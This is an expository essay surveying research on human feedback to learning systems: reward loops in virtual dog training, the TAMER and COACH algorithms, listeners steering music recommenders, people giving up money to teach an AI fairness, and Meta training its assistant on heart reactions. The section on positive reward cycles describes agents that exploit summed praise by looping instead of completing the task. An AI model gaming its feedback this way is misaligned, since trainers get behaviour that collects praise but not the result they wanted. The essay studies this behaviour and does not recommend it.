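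Newer systems could make it easier for people to discover that their expressions have an effect. Frowning didn't change the prerecorded taxi runs, so the people watching them had no effect to notice. But if a car responded to confused looks, like the one in Ford's patent application, its driver could easily notice. People who train a robot with brain recordings could likewise learn which thoughts make it do what they want.

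A developer could check for such changes by occasionally asking users what they wanted and comparing their answers with their expressions. If the two became less closely related after users learned how the system worked, the developer would have a reason to rely less on faces. Jaques and colleagues made such a comparison in their pilot study, but only once, before training began.

### Praise as a message

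Even when people give feedback deliberately and honestly, an agent can learn the wrong thing from it if its goal is to collect praise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, distinguish two ways of understanding a treat for a dog, as an incentive to repeat an action for more treats or as a message that the action was right.

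Suppose a dog stands on a path beside a flowerbed, one step from its owner's house. The owner wants it to go inside. She scolds it for stepping into the flowerbed (−0.5) and gives it a treat for stepping back onto the path (+1) or entering the house (+1). Entering the house ends the lesson. Each reaction makes sense as a message, but a dog that adds up its feedback gains 0.5 every time it steps into the flowerbed and back onto the path.

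| What the dog does | Total feedback |
|---|---|
| Enters the house at once | 1 |
| Steps into the flowerbed and back once, then enters | −0.5 + 1 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Does this four times, then enters | (4 × 0.5) + 1 = 3 |

If the lesson could go on forever, the dog would do best never to enter the house. Impatience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a reward loses 10% of its value for each step the dog has to wait, entering at once is worth 1, but making the detour once is worth −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21.

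Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. The owner could remove it by making the scolding at least as strong as the reward for returning to the path, or by giving treats only for going into the house. A TAMER agent wouldn't fall into this loop, because from the path it would predict a reward of 1 for the house and −0.5 for the flowerbed, and so go inside.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people create such loops by asking 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step, and people responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said which combinations of punishment and reward they thought a dog would accept. Based on these judgements, 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile.

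In a later experiment, 180 people used feedback to train programs over ten short sessions. Some of the programs tried to maximize their total feedback, while others treated it as evidence of which actions the trainer wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the programs that treated feedback as evidence consistently learned to enter the house. The others went back and forth collecting praise. Their trainers could see this but didn't reward the steps along the path any less than other trainers did.

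Trainers praised a learner less as it improved. When a dog performed perfectly for seven sessions in a row, people's rewards fell enough that one long loop through the garden no longer clearly brought a net reward. But they kept rewarding correct steps, which they would have had little reason to do if they meant the rewards as incentives and the dog already knew the way.

So people don't generally plan their praise as a system of incentives, though it's less clear from the experiments what message they mean to send. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people mostly rewarded the correct steps, as Ho and colleagues had expected. Another 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. These 16 may have been teaching the dog to stay out of the garden before teaching it where to go. An agent that took their praise to mean "this is the best step" would be wrong too.

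People seem to use punishment in a similar way with one another. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

A teacher may praise a beginner for something that would disappoint them in an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people train agents this way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They had people recruited online train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They described the dog as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and in the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route.

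The researchers compared people's responses to the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| How the dog had behaved before | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Badly | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Well | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the dog's step if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to punish it otherwise. Their responses didn't differ significantly depending on whether the earlier behaviour was alright or good, so there is no sign that people punished a dog more for getting worse than for failing to improve.

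People may have been performing if they praised the bad dog because they thought encouragement would help it learn. But a slow route may also look better to someone who has just watched a dog walk through forbidden squares twice. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If people gave the same ratings when they knew the dog couldn't learn from them, the contrast with the earlier walks would be enough to explain the result.

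Either way, an agent can't treat the reward for an action as a fixed property of that action. Knox and Stone had already suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so they designed TAMER to keep updating its predictions. But updating can go wrong when praise merely becomes less enthusiastic.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, rewarding it many times in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward.

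Suppose, for example, that the robot predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 2 for moving, and the trainer gives it a reward of 1 for staying. TAMER treats this as evidence that 5 was too high. With a learning rate of 0.8, the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.8 × (1 − 5) = 1.8, below the 2 for moving. The robot therefore stops staying, although the trainer meant the reward to confirm that staying was still right.

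MacGlashan and colleagues designed another method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), to avoid this. It treats feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour, a quantity known as the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the agent currently does

If a slow but safe route is worth 5 and the agent usually takes one worth 2, the slow route has an advantage of 3 and deserves praise. Once the agent usually takes a route worth 8, the slow route's advantage falls to −3 and it deserves criticism. When the agent always takes the best route, that route's advantage is zero, so a trainer who stops praising it isn't expressing disapproval. In COACH, positive feedback always makes an action more likely and negative feedback always makes it less likely, regardless of the trainer's earlier feedback.

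The researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones. The comparison favoured COACH, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

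COACH also depends on an assumption about what people mean by their feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that it can perform poorly whether trainers judge an action against the agent's current behaviour, against the behaviour they want, or by its immediate reward. The paper also proved that a modified version eventually learns from all three kinds of feedback. A developer usually can't know in advance which kind a trainer will give, and one trainer may well mix them.

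The trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments adjusted their feedback as a dog improved, but didn't reduce their praise when a program was exploiting it. They seem to have been teaching an imagined learner that understood what they meant, rather than the program itself. People's feedback therefore adapts only so far to the algorithm that uses it. These trainers could at least see what their learner did after every step, whereas music service listeners have to infer the effect of skipping a song from later recommendations.

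## Listeners who steer a music recommender

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether listeners adjust their behaviour to an algorithm. The researchers changed only what participants believed about the algorithm. They built a music player that worked much like Spotify and recruited 750 people online to use it. They analysed data from 657 participants, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

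### Different instructions, the same songs

Everyone listened in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. At the start, the researchers told a random half that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and then recommend songs for them to judge. They told the other half that the aim was to learn what the general population likes, and promised no recommendations.

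In the first session, everyone was told to behave as they would on a service like Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, a random third of the participants got that instruction again. Another third were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and the rest that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song.

In fact, the player chose songs at random throughout both sessions, whatever people did. Nobody can observe a listener's taste directly, so if a real service changes its algorithm and likes go up, people may prefer the new songs, or they may be using the like button differently. In the experiment, random assignment made the groups similar in taste on average, and they all heard songs from the same pool, so systematic differences in their behaviour had to come from the instructions.

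| Change in behaviour | Told that likes count | Told that listening time counts | Promised recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks, such as pausing | No clear change | No clear change | +6.9 |
| Average time per song | No clear change | No clear change | Roughly 20% shorter |

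In the middle two columns, the comparison group is people who learned nothing about the algorithm, and in the last column it is people who expected no recommendations. People pressed like or dislike 11.7 times on average if they thought likes counted, and 6.4 times if they thought listening time counted.

Telling people that an algorithm watches their likes is close to asking them to like more songs, so some participants may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. This is a weaker explanation for why people pressed the buttons less when told about listening time, since that message didn't mention likes. They had probably assumed until then that likes mattered, as on other services.

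The message about listening time had a weaker effect on listening itself. People who heard it seemed to vary their listening time more from song to song, as they would if they spent longer on songs they wanted more of and less on the rest, but this difference could be due to chance.

The promise of recommendations is better evidence of steering, because it gave people a reason to influence the algorithm without suggesting how. People who were promised recommendations gave more feedback and moved through songs faster, as they might if they were trying to teach an algorithm a lot in ten minutes. The effect on likes and dislikes was also larger among people who used music services more than once a week (+4.7) than among the others (+1.5), and frequent users presumably care more about getting good recommendations. But people may instead have given more feedback because a study about discovering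 music sounded more interesting than one about the general population.

Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that listeners who expected no recommendations responded less to the messages about likes and listening time. This is hard to explain if people adapted only to get better songs for themselves, because these listeners would then have had little reason to care what the algorithm counted. They may have steered out of habit, or to help the researchers' algorithm learn. Either way they were performing, but perhaps only partly for their own benefit.

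### Enjoyment now or later

The experiment tests a model in which a listener's reaction to a song affects which songs come next. If U is the enjoyment a person gets from reacting to a song in a certain way, a strategic listener tries to maximize

U(song 1, reaction 1) + U(song 2, reaction 2) + … + U(song T, reaction T)

A naive listener behaves as if T were 1. The promise of recommendations increased T, and the messages about likes and listening time changed people's beliefs about how each reaction would affect later songs.

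Listeners lose almost no enjoyment by pressing like or dislike, but they do lose some by skipping a good song. Skipping can still be worthwhile if the algorithm would otherwise give too much weight to the song being played to the end.

Suppose Lena enjoys four in five rock songs and three in five country songs. Her music service sorts listeners into just three groups: those who play rock, those who play country and those who play anything. It gives the first two groups only their own genre, apart from an occasional test song, and gives the third an equal mix of both. One day it plays Lena a country song as a test, and she likes it.

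| What Lena does with country songs she likes | What the service concludes | What it plays | Songs she enjoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays them | She likes both genres | Half rock, half country | 70% |
| Skips them | She likes only rock | Almost all rock | Almost 80% |

Lena gives up a few minutes of pleasure by skipping the song, but she gets nearly ten more songs she enjoys in every hundred. The service now estimates that she likes no country music, although she likes 60% of it.

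The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from the earlier model by Cen and colleagues, which uses comedies and horror films. In their version, a viewer who ignores a comedy they like raises the share of enjoyable films from 50% to about 80%. The service benefits too, because people play more of what it offers. It also has no obvious way to discover its mistake, because Lena plays rock and skips country, as it expects.

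### When the algorithm changes

The mistake starts to matter when the service changes its algorithm. Suppose it now plays explicit songs a quarter as often as before. All the rock songs Lena likes are explicit, and none of the country songs are. On her rock playlist, four explicit songs she likes now get as much time together as one clean song she dislikes, so she enjoys 50% of what she hears. A country playlist would give her 60%, and a mixture of the two about 57%. Lena therefore starts playing country and skipping rock.

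The service couldn't have predicted this from its records, which suggested that Lena would keep skipping every country song and play about half of her rock playlist. Like the Facebook user who left interesting posts unclicked, she had been adapting to the old algorithm.

Cen and colleagues prove that a service can forecast that a change will lead people to play fewer of its recommendations when it would actually lead them to play more. Even a tiny change can cause this error, because a small difference may be enough to make another strategy the best one for users. But if users react naively, the service can make its forecasting error as small as it likes by modelling their behaviour in enough detail.

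The example also helps explain why a more detailed model of users can leave them worse off. Lena gets a good playlist because the service misclassifies her as a rock fan. If the service added a category that better matched her skips but came with a playlist she disliked, she would have to skip even more songs she likes or settle for worse recommendations.

The music player experiment suggests how large such errors could be. Two groups heard random songs from the same pool, but one used the like and dislike buttons 80% more than the other because of a sentence or two about the algorithm. If a company began to rely on likes and its users noticed, it might see a similar rise and conclude that its recommendations had improved. Cen and colleagues point out that people may even press like more often because the new songs are worse and they want to steer the algorithm toward different ones.

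A recommender can also learn the wrong thing when nobody is trying to steer it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from this. After the campaign ended, the recommender kept using what it had learned, though circumstances had changed, and the platform remained more engaging.

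### How many people steer

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly pick whatever they like best at the time, without strategy. Surveys suggest that steering is more common than this prediction implies, though they probably exaggerate how common it is.

At the end of the music experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% gave answers that clearly described steering, 28% didn't, and the rest were ambiguous. The question gave examples of steering, which may have encouraged people to say yes. The researchers also had ChatGPT sort the answers ten times, and the share it counted as steering varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

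Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed 100 American TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023) and found that almost 60% did something to shape their feeds. One described being "careful to watch completely videos that fall under the correct category", even when they weren't interested. About 30% said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record what they watched. Some wanted to see videos without filling their feeds with similar ones, but others wanted to hide something embarrassing, which isn't necessarily steering.

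In the survey for *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 53% of 234 TikTok users and 54% of 392 Netflix users said they used thumbs-up or thumbs-down to change what they would see. That is largely what those buttons are for, and someone who uses them to get more of a show they enjoyed isn't misleading anyone. On TikTok, 51% said they reacted strategically to unwanted content, for example by scrolling past it faster, compared with 31% on Netflix. Only 11% on TikTok and 7% on Netflix said they watched or liked things they didn't enjoy, either to be polite or to support the creator.

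A large minority of users, and perhaps a majority on TikTok, seem to steer their recommendations at least sometimes. None of these surveys measures what share of all skips and likes is strategic, which a company would need to know to judge how inaccurate its data are.

### Acting like a typical fan

Steering can be a bigger burden for people with unusual tastes. Haupt and colleagues show this with a signalling game, in which one player acts so that another can infer something about them. The service commits to a recommendation rule, tries out different kinds of content on a new user, and then uses what the user played to choose what to recommend. The service has exactly the same goals as its users, so any harm comes from misunderstanding rather than a conflict of interest.

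Their main example, put in terms of music, has a majority and a minority who both like mainstream songs. The majority also likes pop, say, and the minority also likes folk. The service recommends folk to anyone who has played a folk song or nothing yet. It recommends pop to everyone else, though the minority never enjoys pop.

Suppose folk fans, the minority, like 90% of mainstream songs and 90% of folk songs. The trial period is so short that a folk fan who plays everything they like has about a 19% chance of playing a mainstream song but no folk, and the service would mistake them for a pop fan. In the model's units, good recommendations are worth 1.8 points to a folk fan, so this risk lowers their expected score by about 0.35 points (0.19 × 1.8). The mainstream songs they would enjoy during the trial add only 0.30 points, so they do better by skipping all mainstream music, while pop fans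 can play whatever they like.

The service then wrongly infers that folk fans dislike mainstream music. In the example, folk fans also play folk songs they don't like, as some TikTok users reported doing with videos. That part of the argument seems weaker, because listeners who avoid everything else already get folk recommendations and gain nothing by playing extra folk songs.

Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups, a user would do at least as well if the other members of their group stopped exaggerating their tastes. Each person exaggerates to make themselves easier to recognise, but together they teach the service an exaggerated picture of the group, which is harder for an ordinary member to match.

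Their survey suggests that people already use stereotypes to steer recommendations. When the researchers asked participants which videos they would watch to get more sport, most chose beard-cutting or weight loss from the options offered. More than half of participants explained their choices by what men and women traditionally watch. The questions were hypothetical and offered few options, but the answers show how someone trying to get football videos could end up with a profile full of other things the algorithm associates with men.

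### Boosting an overlooked song together

Listeners can also act together to change what a service recommends to other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) analyses campaigns in which people deliberately engage with content they think an algorithm suppresses.

Many recommenders fill in missing ratings by looking for patterns shared by many users. To save time and data, they may ignore weaker patterns, including the tastes of small groups. Suppose 100 listeners like only a popular song, four others like only a niche song, and each listener rates their song 5. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 50 for the popular song and 10 for the niche one. If the service drops patterns weaker than 12, it learns nothing about the niche song and recommends the popular one to everyone.

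Now suppose 50 of the popular song's fans rate the niche song 2, though they have no interest in it. After allowing for the overlap between the two audiences, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 13.8, so the service keeps that pattern. The four niche listeners now get their song, and the 50 fans still get the popular one because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche song above 5, the service would have wrongly classified them as fans of the niche song.

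Fedorova and colleagues identify general conditions under which such a campaign helps some users without making anyone else's recommendations worse. The platform can benefit even when users mean the campaign as a protest, because its recommendations improve and engagement rises.

They also simulated a campaign with reading records from Goodreads, a site where people list and rate books. They trained a language model on records from 85,238 people to pick two books out of four for each reader. For ten overlooked authors, the original model picked the author's book for between 7% and 58% of the test readers who wanted it. In the simulated campaign, 80% of the fans of popular books added one of these books to their lists and engaged with one of the authors. The figure then rose to at least 90% for every author, while overall accuracy barely changed.

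A very large campaign can therefore work, but a real one is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The percentages are also rough, because only 10 to 26 test readers wanted each author's book. An algorithm also can't easily tell a good cause from a bad one, because fans pushing a favourite artist on everyone else, or bots paid to do so, would leave similar records.

### Control and its costs

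Steering gives people some influence over a system they otherwise can't adjust much, and it can give the system accurate information. One participant in the music experiment wrote, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink", and gave the song a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. The thumbs-up misrepresented the listener's opinion of the song, but it accurately showed what they wanted to hear next. A service choosing the next song might learn more from it than from an honest thumbs-down, but one estimating how many people like that song would get the wrong answer.

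Steering a recommender can make listening less enjoyable, as with Lena's skipped song, and it takes effort. Participants described keeping several YouTube accounts, leaving playlists running for a day or two to change their recommendations, and worrying when a friend wanted to search for music on their phone. One tried to be "purposefully unpredictable" by liking videos they disliked and disliking ones they liked. These tactics depend on guesses about how the algorithm works. The experiment didn't test whether steering got anyone better songs, so users may have less control than they think.

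A service could reduce the need to steer by promising not to learn from certain reactions. Haupt and colleagues suggest doing this for mainstream content, so folk fans could enjoy a hit without being mistaken for pop fans. In their example, this makes the trial period more enjoyable but gives the service less evidence, so later recommendations can get worse. They also suggest choosing trial songs that people are likely to enjoy and that reveal more about their tastes.

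Cen and colleagues recommend letting users switch between several algorithms and giving them better ways to say what is wrong. Lena could then choose a rock playlist when she wanted one and play country songs at other times without worrying about how they would affect her recommendations. Explicit feedback would similarly let a listener enjoy a song to the end and still ask for fewer like it.

A recommender can give users no reason to steer it and still be bad. Cen and colleagues note that an algorithm that recommends only videos everyone dislikes is strategyproof, meaning nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. They therefore call an algorithm trustworthy only if users gain nothing by steering it and get at least a certain level of benefit when they react naturally.

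## Players who reject money to teach an AI fairness

Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis tested whether people would give up money to change what an AI learns, even if only strangers would benefit. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that Treiman got the idea from her own social media feed, where she swipes quickly past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them.

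### Splitting ten dollars

The researchers used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. People often reject offers of less than about $3, although a responder who cared only about money would accept them. Rejecting a $2 offer costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so it is a cheap way to punish greed.

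*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two experiments with this game. In the first, 213 people recruited through Prolific played 24 rounds as the responder. They believed half the offers came from an AI and half from other people, but saw only an icon for each. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted those up to $3 as unfair.

The researchers told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. In every round, these players saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

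Nobody told the players how the AI would learn, so they had to guess whether rejecting low offers would lead it to make fairer ones. It would if the AI were designed to earn as much as possible as a proposer. Suppose responders accept 80% of $3 offers, which leave the AI $7, and all $5 offers. The AI earns an average of 0.8 × $7 = $5.60 by offering $3 and only $5 by offering $5, so it offers $3. If responders start accepting only 60% of the $3 offers, these earn the AI just $4.20 on average, and it switches to $5. But an AI designed to keep players' earnings low would learn to keep making low offers, since a player who rejects an offer gets nothing.

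Players who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the other players, but rejected fair offers about as often. Whether an offer came from the AI or a person made no clear difference, although most earlier experiments found that people accept unfair offers more readily from a computer than from a person. Treiman and colleagues suggest that an icon of a person may not make people as angry as a proposer they can see.

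Some players may have rejected unfair offers out of self-interest, because they believed that training the AI would earn them more later. Only one round, picked at random, counted towards the bonus, and players received 5% of what they had earned in it. If every amount came up equally often, rejecting all the unfair offers cost a player about five cents on average. The bonus would rise to 15% in the follow-up session. If half the offers in that session came from the AI, and training had raised them by an average of a dollar, the player could expect to gain 7.5 cents, which is more than they had given up.

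### When somebody else meets the AI

In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues added a group who were told that other participants would encounter the AI they trained, but they never would. The test statistics from the two experiments imply roughly the following effects on how often players rejected unfair offers, compared with players who were told nothing about training.

| What players believed | Players training an AI | Players not training one | Size of the effect |
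|---|---|---|---|
| They would meet the AI (first experiment) | 110 | 103 | d = 0.36 |
| They would meet the AI (second experiment) | 127 | 101 | d = 0.62 |
| Other people would meet the AI (second experiment) | 107 | 101 | d = 0.69 |

For the largest of these effects, if you picked one player who was training an AI and one who wasn't at random, the one training the AI would reject more unfair offers about 69% of the time. The first two rows describe the same condition, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

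People were about as willing to reject unfair offers for strangers as for themselves. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference much larger than 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups. In the second experiment, both groups that trained an AI also accepted fewer $4 offers, which the researchers had counted as fair. Some players apparently wanted to teach the AI to offer closer to half.

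Treiman and colleagues point out that players who seemed generous may have trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five studies and again found that people changed their behavior in the same way whether or not they could benefit from it. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In one, the researchers removed the webcam picture in case it made people feel watched and behave better, but players training an AI still gave up money by rejecting unfair offers.

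TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version in which players learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI afterwards. The results were again very similar, which is hard to explain if players were trying to help the next participant or hoping that the next participant would help them. They may have imagined that the AI would be used elsewhere. Or the mention of training may have reminded them that other people would consider some offers unfair, without making them think about who would benefit.

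The researchers didn't ask players about their motives. Kool told WashU that players may not have felt much obligation to make AI more ethical and could "just be taking the easy way out". He said the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

If that is right, these players were still performing for the AI, but they weren't necessarily trying to teach it.

### After the training ends

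GovTech reports that participants returned two or three days after the first session and played again. The researchers told them they were no longer training an AI, but those who had trained one in the first session kept rejecting unfair offers.

Once the players believed the training was over, they were no longer performing for the AI, much as the flight attendant who stayed elated after a long trip was no longer performing for her passengers. Performing had apparently changed what the players did afterwards.

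Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual. Psychologists usually use "habit" for something a person has repeated until a familiar situation triggers it, even when it no longer serves a purpose. The players did continue the behaviour when it no longer served a purpose, but they had repeated it very little, since the first session took only about five minutes and included 24 decisions, and half of the offers were fair.

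Players may instead have wanted to be consistent. Someone who turned down $2 on Monday as an insult might feel foolish taking it on Thursday. Players would have to remember their earlier choice, but that isn't difficult after two or three days.

The players' view of fairness may also have changed. Having to set an example for an AI could make people think about what a fair split is, and they might go on believing their answer. Other research suggests that attitudes to unfair offers can change fairly quickly. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, participants responded to offers in the ultimatum game, learned about other people's preferences, and then responded to offers from new strangers. They could learn to dislike inequality, whether it hurt or favoured them. Treiman's players had nobody to learn from, so any change in their views would have had to come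 from their own thinking.

Disappointment could explain the result for some groups. Players who had spent the first session teaching an AI to be fair may have expected better offers in the second. When they got $2 again, they may have been angrier than players who had not expected an improvement.

Researchers could test these explanations by changing the second session. If the behaviour is a habit, it should be stronger after 200 rounds than after 24, and weaker if the game looks different on the screen. If people have changed their minds about fairness, they should also judge unfair splits between two strangers more harshly, a kind of decision they have never made before. A wish to be consistent should matter less after a few months, when people have forgotten what they did. Disappointment should disappear if the researchers tell players the offers come from an AI that nobody has trained.

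Whatever the explanation, a developer can't find out how people normally behave by letting them train an AI and then telling them that the training is over. The developer has to observe them beforehand, or observe different people.

### Intuition or calculation

In the experiments described so far, players trained an AI proposer, so they could have rejected unfair offers out of fairness or self-interest. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these motives by having players train an AI responder. In a follow-up session, it would respond to offers from either the players themselves or other participants.

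This reverses the selfish strategy. Suppose a player accepts an offer of $1 and the AI learns to accept such offers too. In the follow-up session, the player can offer the AI $1 and keep $9. Accepting therefore earns the player money in both sessions, while rejecting unfair offers loses money now and trains the AI to reject the player's own low offers later.

Across three experiments, players still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition, guided by social norms, than on deliberate calculation.

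The experiments are good evidence that players weren't simply maximizing their money, but weaker evidence of how much players thought. A player might reject unfair offers after thinking hard about what to teach the AI and deciding that it shouldn't put up with them. Another might reject them despite intending to be selfish, because they failed to see that accepting $1 now would be useful later. Giving some players only a few seconds to decide would be a more direct test, because hurrying should make little difference to people who are already acting on intuition.

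A later paper, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), suggests that people need to take in some information about the training before they change their behavior. Some players could choose whether to let an AI learn from their choices, and whether to read how it would use those choices to train for future participants. Most agreed to the training but didn't read the explanation. They behaved much like people who didn't know about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had much the same effect as a brief one, and people spent about as long reading it.

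Players chose whether to read the information, so those who read it may already have differed from those who didn't. For example, people who care about fairness might be more curious about what an AI will do with their choices. The earlier experiments randomly assigned which players heard about the training, so they give better evidence that the information itself changes behaviour.

Companies that ask for consent may end up mixing data from users who read the notice with data from users who don't. Suppose a fifth of users read it and reject 70% of unfair offers, while the rest reject 50%. The company will record a rejection rate of 54%. If it makes the notice more prominent and half of users read it, the rate will rise to 60%. The company might conclude that its users have become less tolerant of unfairness, when the only change is that more of them know what it does with their data.

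### Beyond a game for pennies

Players in the 2023 experiments could lose at most 15 cents by rejecting an unfair offer. Treiman and colleagues cite research showing that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so a player who gives up 15 cents to teach an AI fairness might not give up $150. The researchers propose raising the stakes to find out at what point people stop giving up money to teach the AI.

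The samples were also narrow. Paid participants on Prolific may be more inclined than other people to do what they think a researcher wants, and a message in every round about training an AI could easily suggest that they should behave differently.

Players also knew exactly how much money there was to divide, so it was obvious which offers were unfair. That is unusual in real bargaining, where a job applicant rarely knows the most an employer would pay and a shopper rarely knows what a product cost the seller. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* compared the ultimatum game with versions in which a buyer, a seller or both lacked this kind of information. Concern for fairness had a strong effect in the ordinary game but less when people knew less. Players need to be able to tell whether an offer is unfair before they can use it to teach an AI about fairness.

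People with more to lose may also respond in ways the ultimatum game doesn't allow, since its players can only accept or reject the next offer. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied how contributors to the photography site Unsplash changed their behaviour when their work became training data for commercial AI. They note that creators can limit access to existing work, choose to make different things, or stop making anything. A photographer who objects to an AI might therefore give it nothing to learn from.

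These limits make it hard to say how often people give something up to teach AI systems in everyday life. But the experiments show that people can choose differently when they think an AI will learn from their choices. A developer who can collect choices made with and without that belief has to decide which to use.

### What people do or what they choose to teach

One reason to prefer people's ordinary behaviour is that an AI often has to predict it. Treiman gave GovTech the example of drivers who are especially careful because they know they are training a self-driving car. The car might learn to drive perfectly, but that could be dangerous in St. Louis, where people often drive through short yellow lights. The driver behind may not expect the car to brake at one.

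Ordinary behaviour may also be a better guide when an AI acts for someone. Suppose an AI bargains for a woman who is offered $3 out of $10 and would happily accept it. If other people have taught the AI to reject anything below $4, it turns down the offer and she gets nothing. Those people may have lost a few cents at most while teaching it, and may never find out that she lost $3 as a result.

People don't necessarily approve of the offers they accept. Someone short of money may take $2 because they need it, even if they think the proposer is being greedy. An AI proposer that learned only from what people accept could learn to make its lowest offers to those who need money most. If these people knew they were training it, they could object to low offers that they would otherwise have to tolerate, and teach it not to make them.

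Treiman and colleagues worry more about this kind of teaching because they think it can lead AI to perpetuate human biases. But rejecting an unfair offer isn't necessarily a mistake. The LessWrong essay *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* points out that self-interest alone doesn't settle how to split the money, because any split can be stable if each player expects the other to insist on it. Proposers can offer a dollar if they know a responder will accept anything, but their best choice is to offer $5 if they know the responder always rejects less. A responder with that reputation may never have to reject anything. The essay suggests that AIs could use a notion of fairness similarly, so people who teach an AI to turn down bad offers may be teaching it to bargain well.

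The argument for using what people teach an AI is weaker when they disagree about what is right, or want the AI to do harm. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman and colleagues also mention decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. One person might teach an AI to favour whoever has waited longest, and another to favour whoever needs the kidney most urgently. Both would be trying to make the AI fair, but averaging their lessons might produce a rule that neither supports. Doctors who train an AI could also teach it to agree with their diagnoses, which would make it less useful for catching their mistakes.

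The players who weren't told about AI training still knew they were in a study, and half of the time they thought they were dealing with another person. Who was watching may have affected their choices too, so a developer shouldn't assume that ordinary behaviour reveals what people really want while teaching distorts it.

Which data is better depends on what the AI is for. A developer who wants to predict how people will respond to offers should use choices made without any mention of training. For an AI that makes offers to people, there is a good case for giving weight to what people choose to teach, after checking for sabotage and for disagreement about what is fair. An AI that bargains for one person should follow that person's instructions where it can, since developers can't tell from either kind of data about other people what she would accept.

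Developers can keep these options open by recording what people believed about training when they made each choice. They could also tell a random half of users that an AI will learn from a given set of choices, promise the other half that it won't, and keep that promise. The difference between the groups would show how much people change their choices when they are teaching. A self-driving car could then learn from ordinary driving what other cars are likely to do at a yellow light, and from deliberate teaching how cautious people want it to be.

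## Ratings and reactions given to chat assistants

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, whether meant as a judgement or a thank-you, can change how the chatbot talks to all its users.

### From a heart to a trained model

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how this works at Meta. Users of Meta AI, the company's assistant, can press and hold one of its messages and choose a heart. The researchers collected a million messages, each with the conversation that led up to it, and labeled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they included enough messages with hearts to make up a tenth of the examples. They then trained a reward model to predict how likely a message was to get one.

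Two other reward models, based on the judgements of trained annotators, scored answers for helpfulness and safety. The researchers had the assistant write four answers to each prompt, picked the one the relevant reward model scored highest, and trained the assistant to write more like that. They made three versions that differed only in how much weight heart reactions had, and tried each on at least a million prompts from real users.

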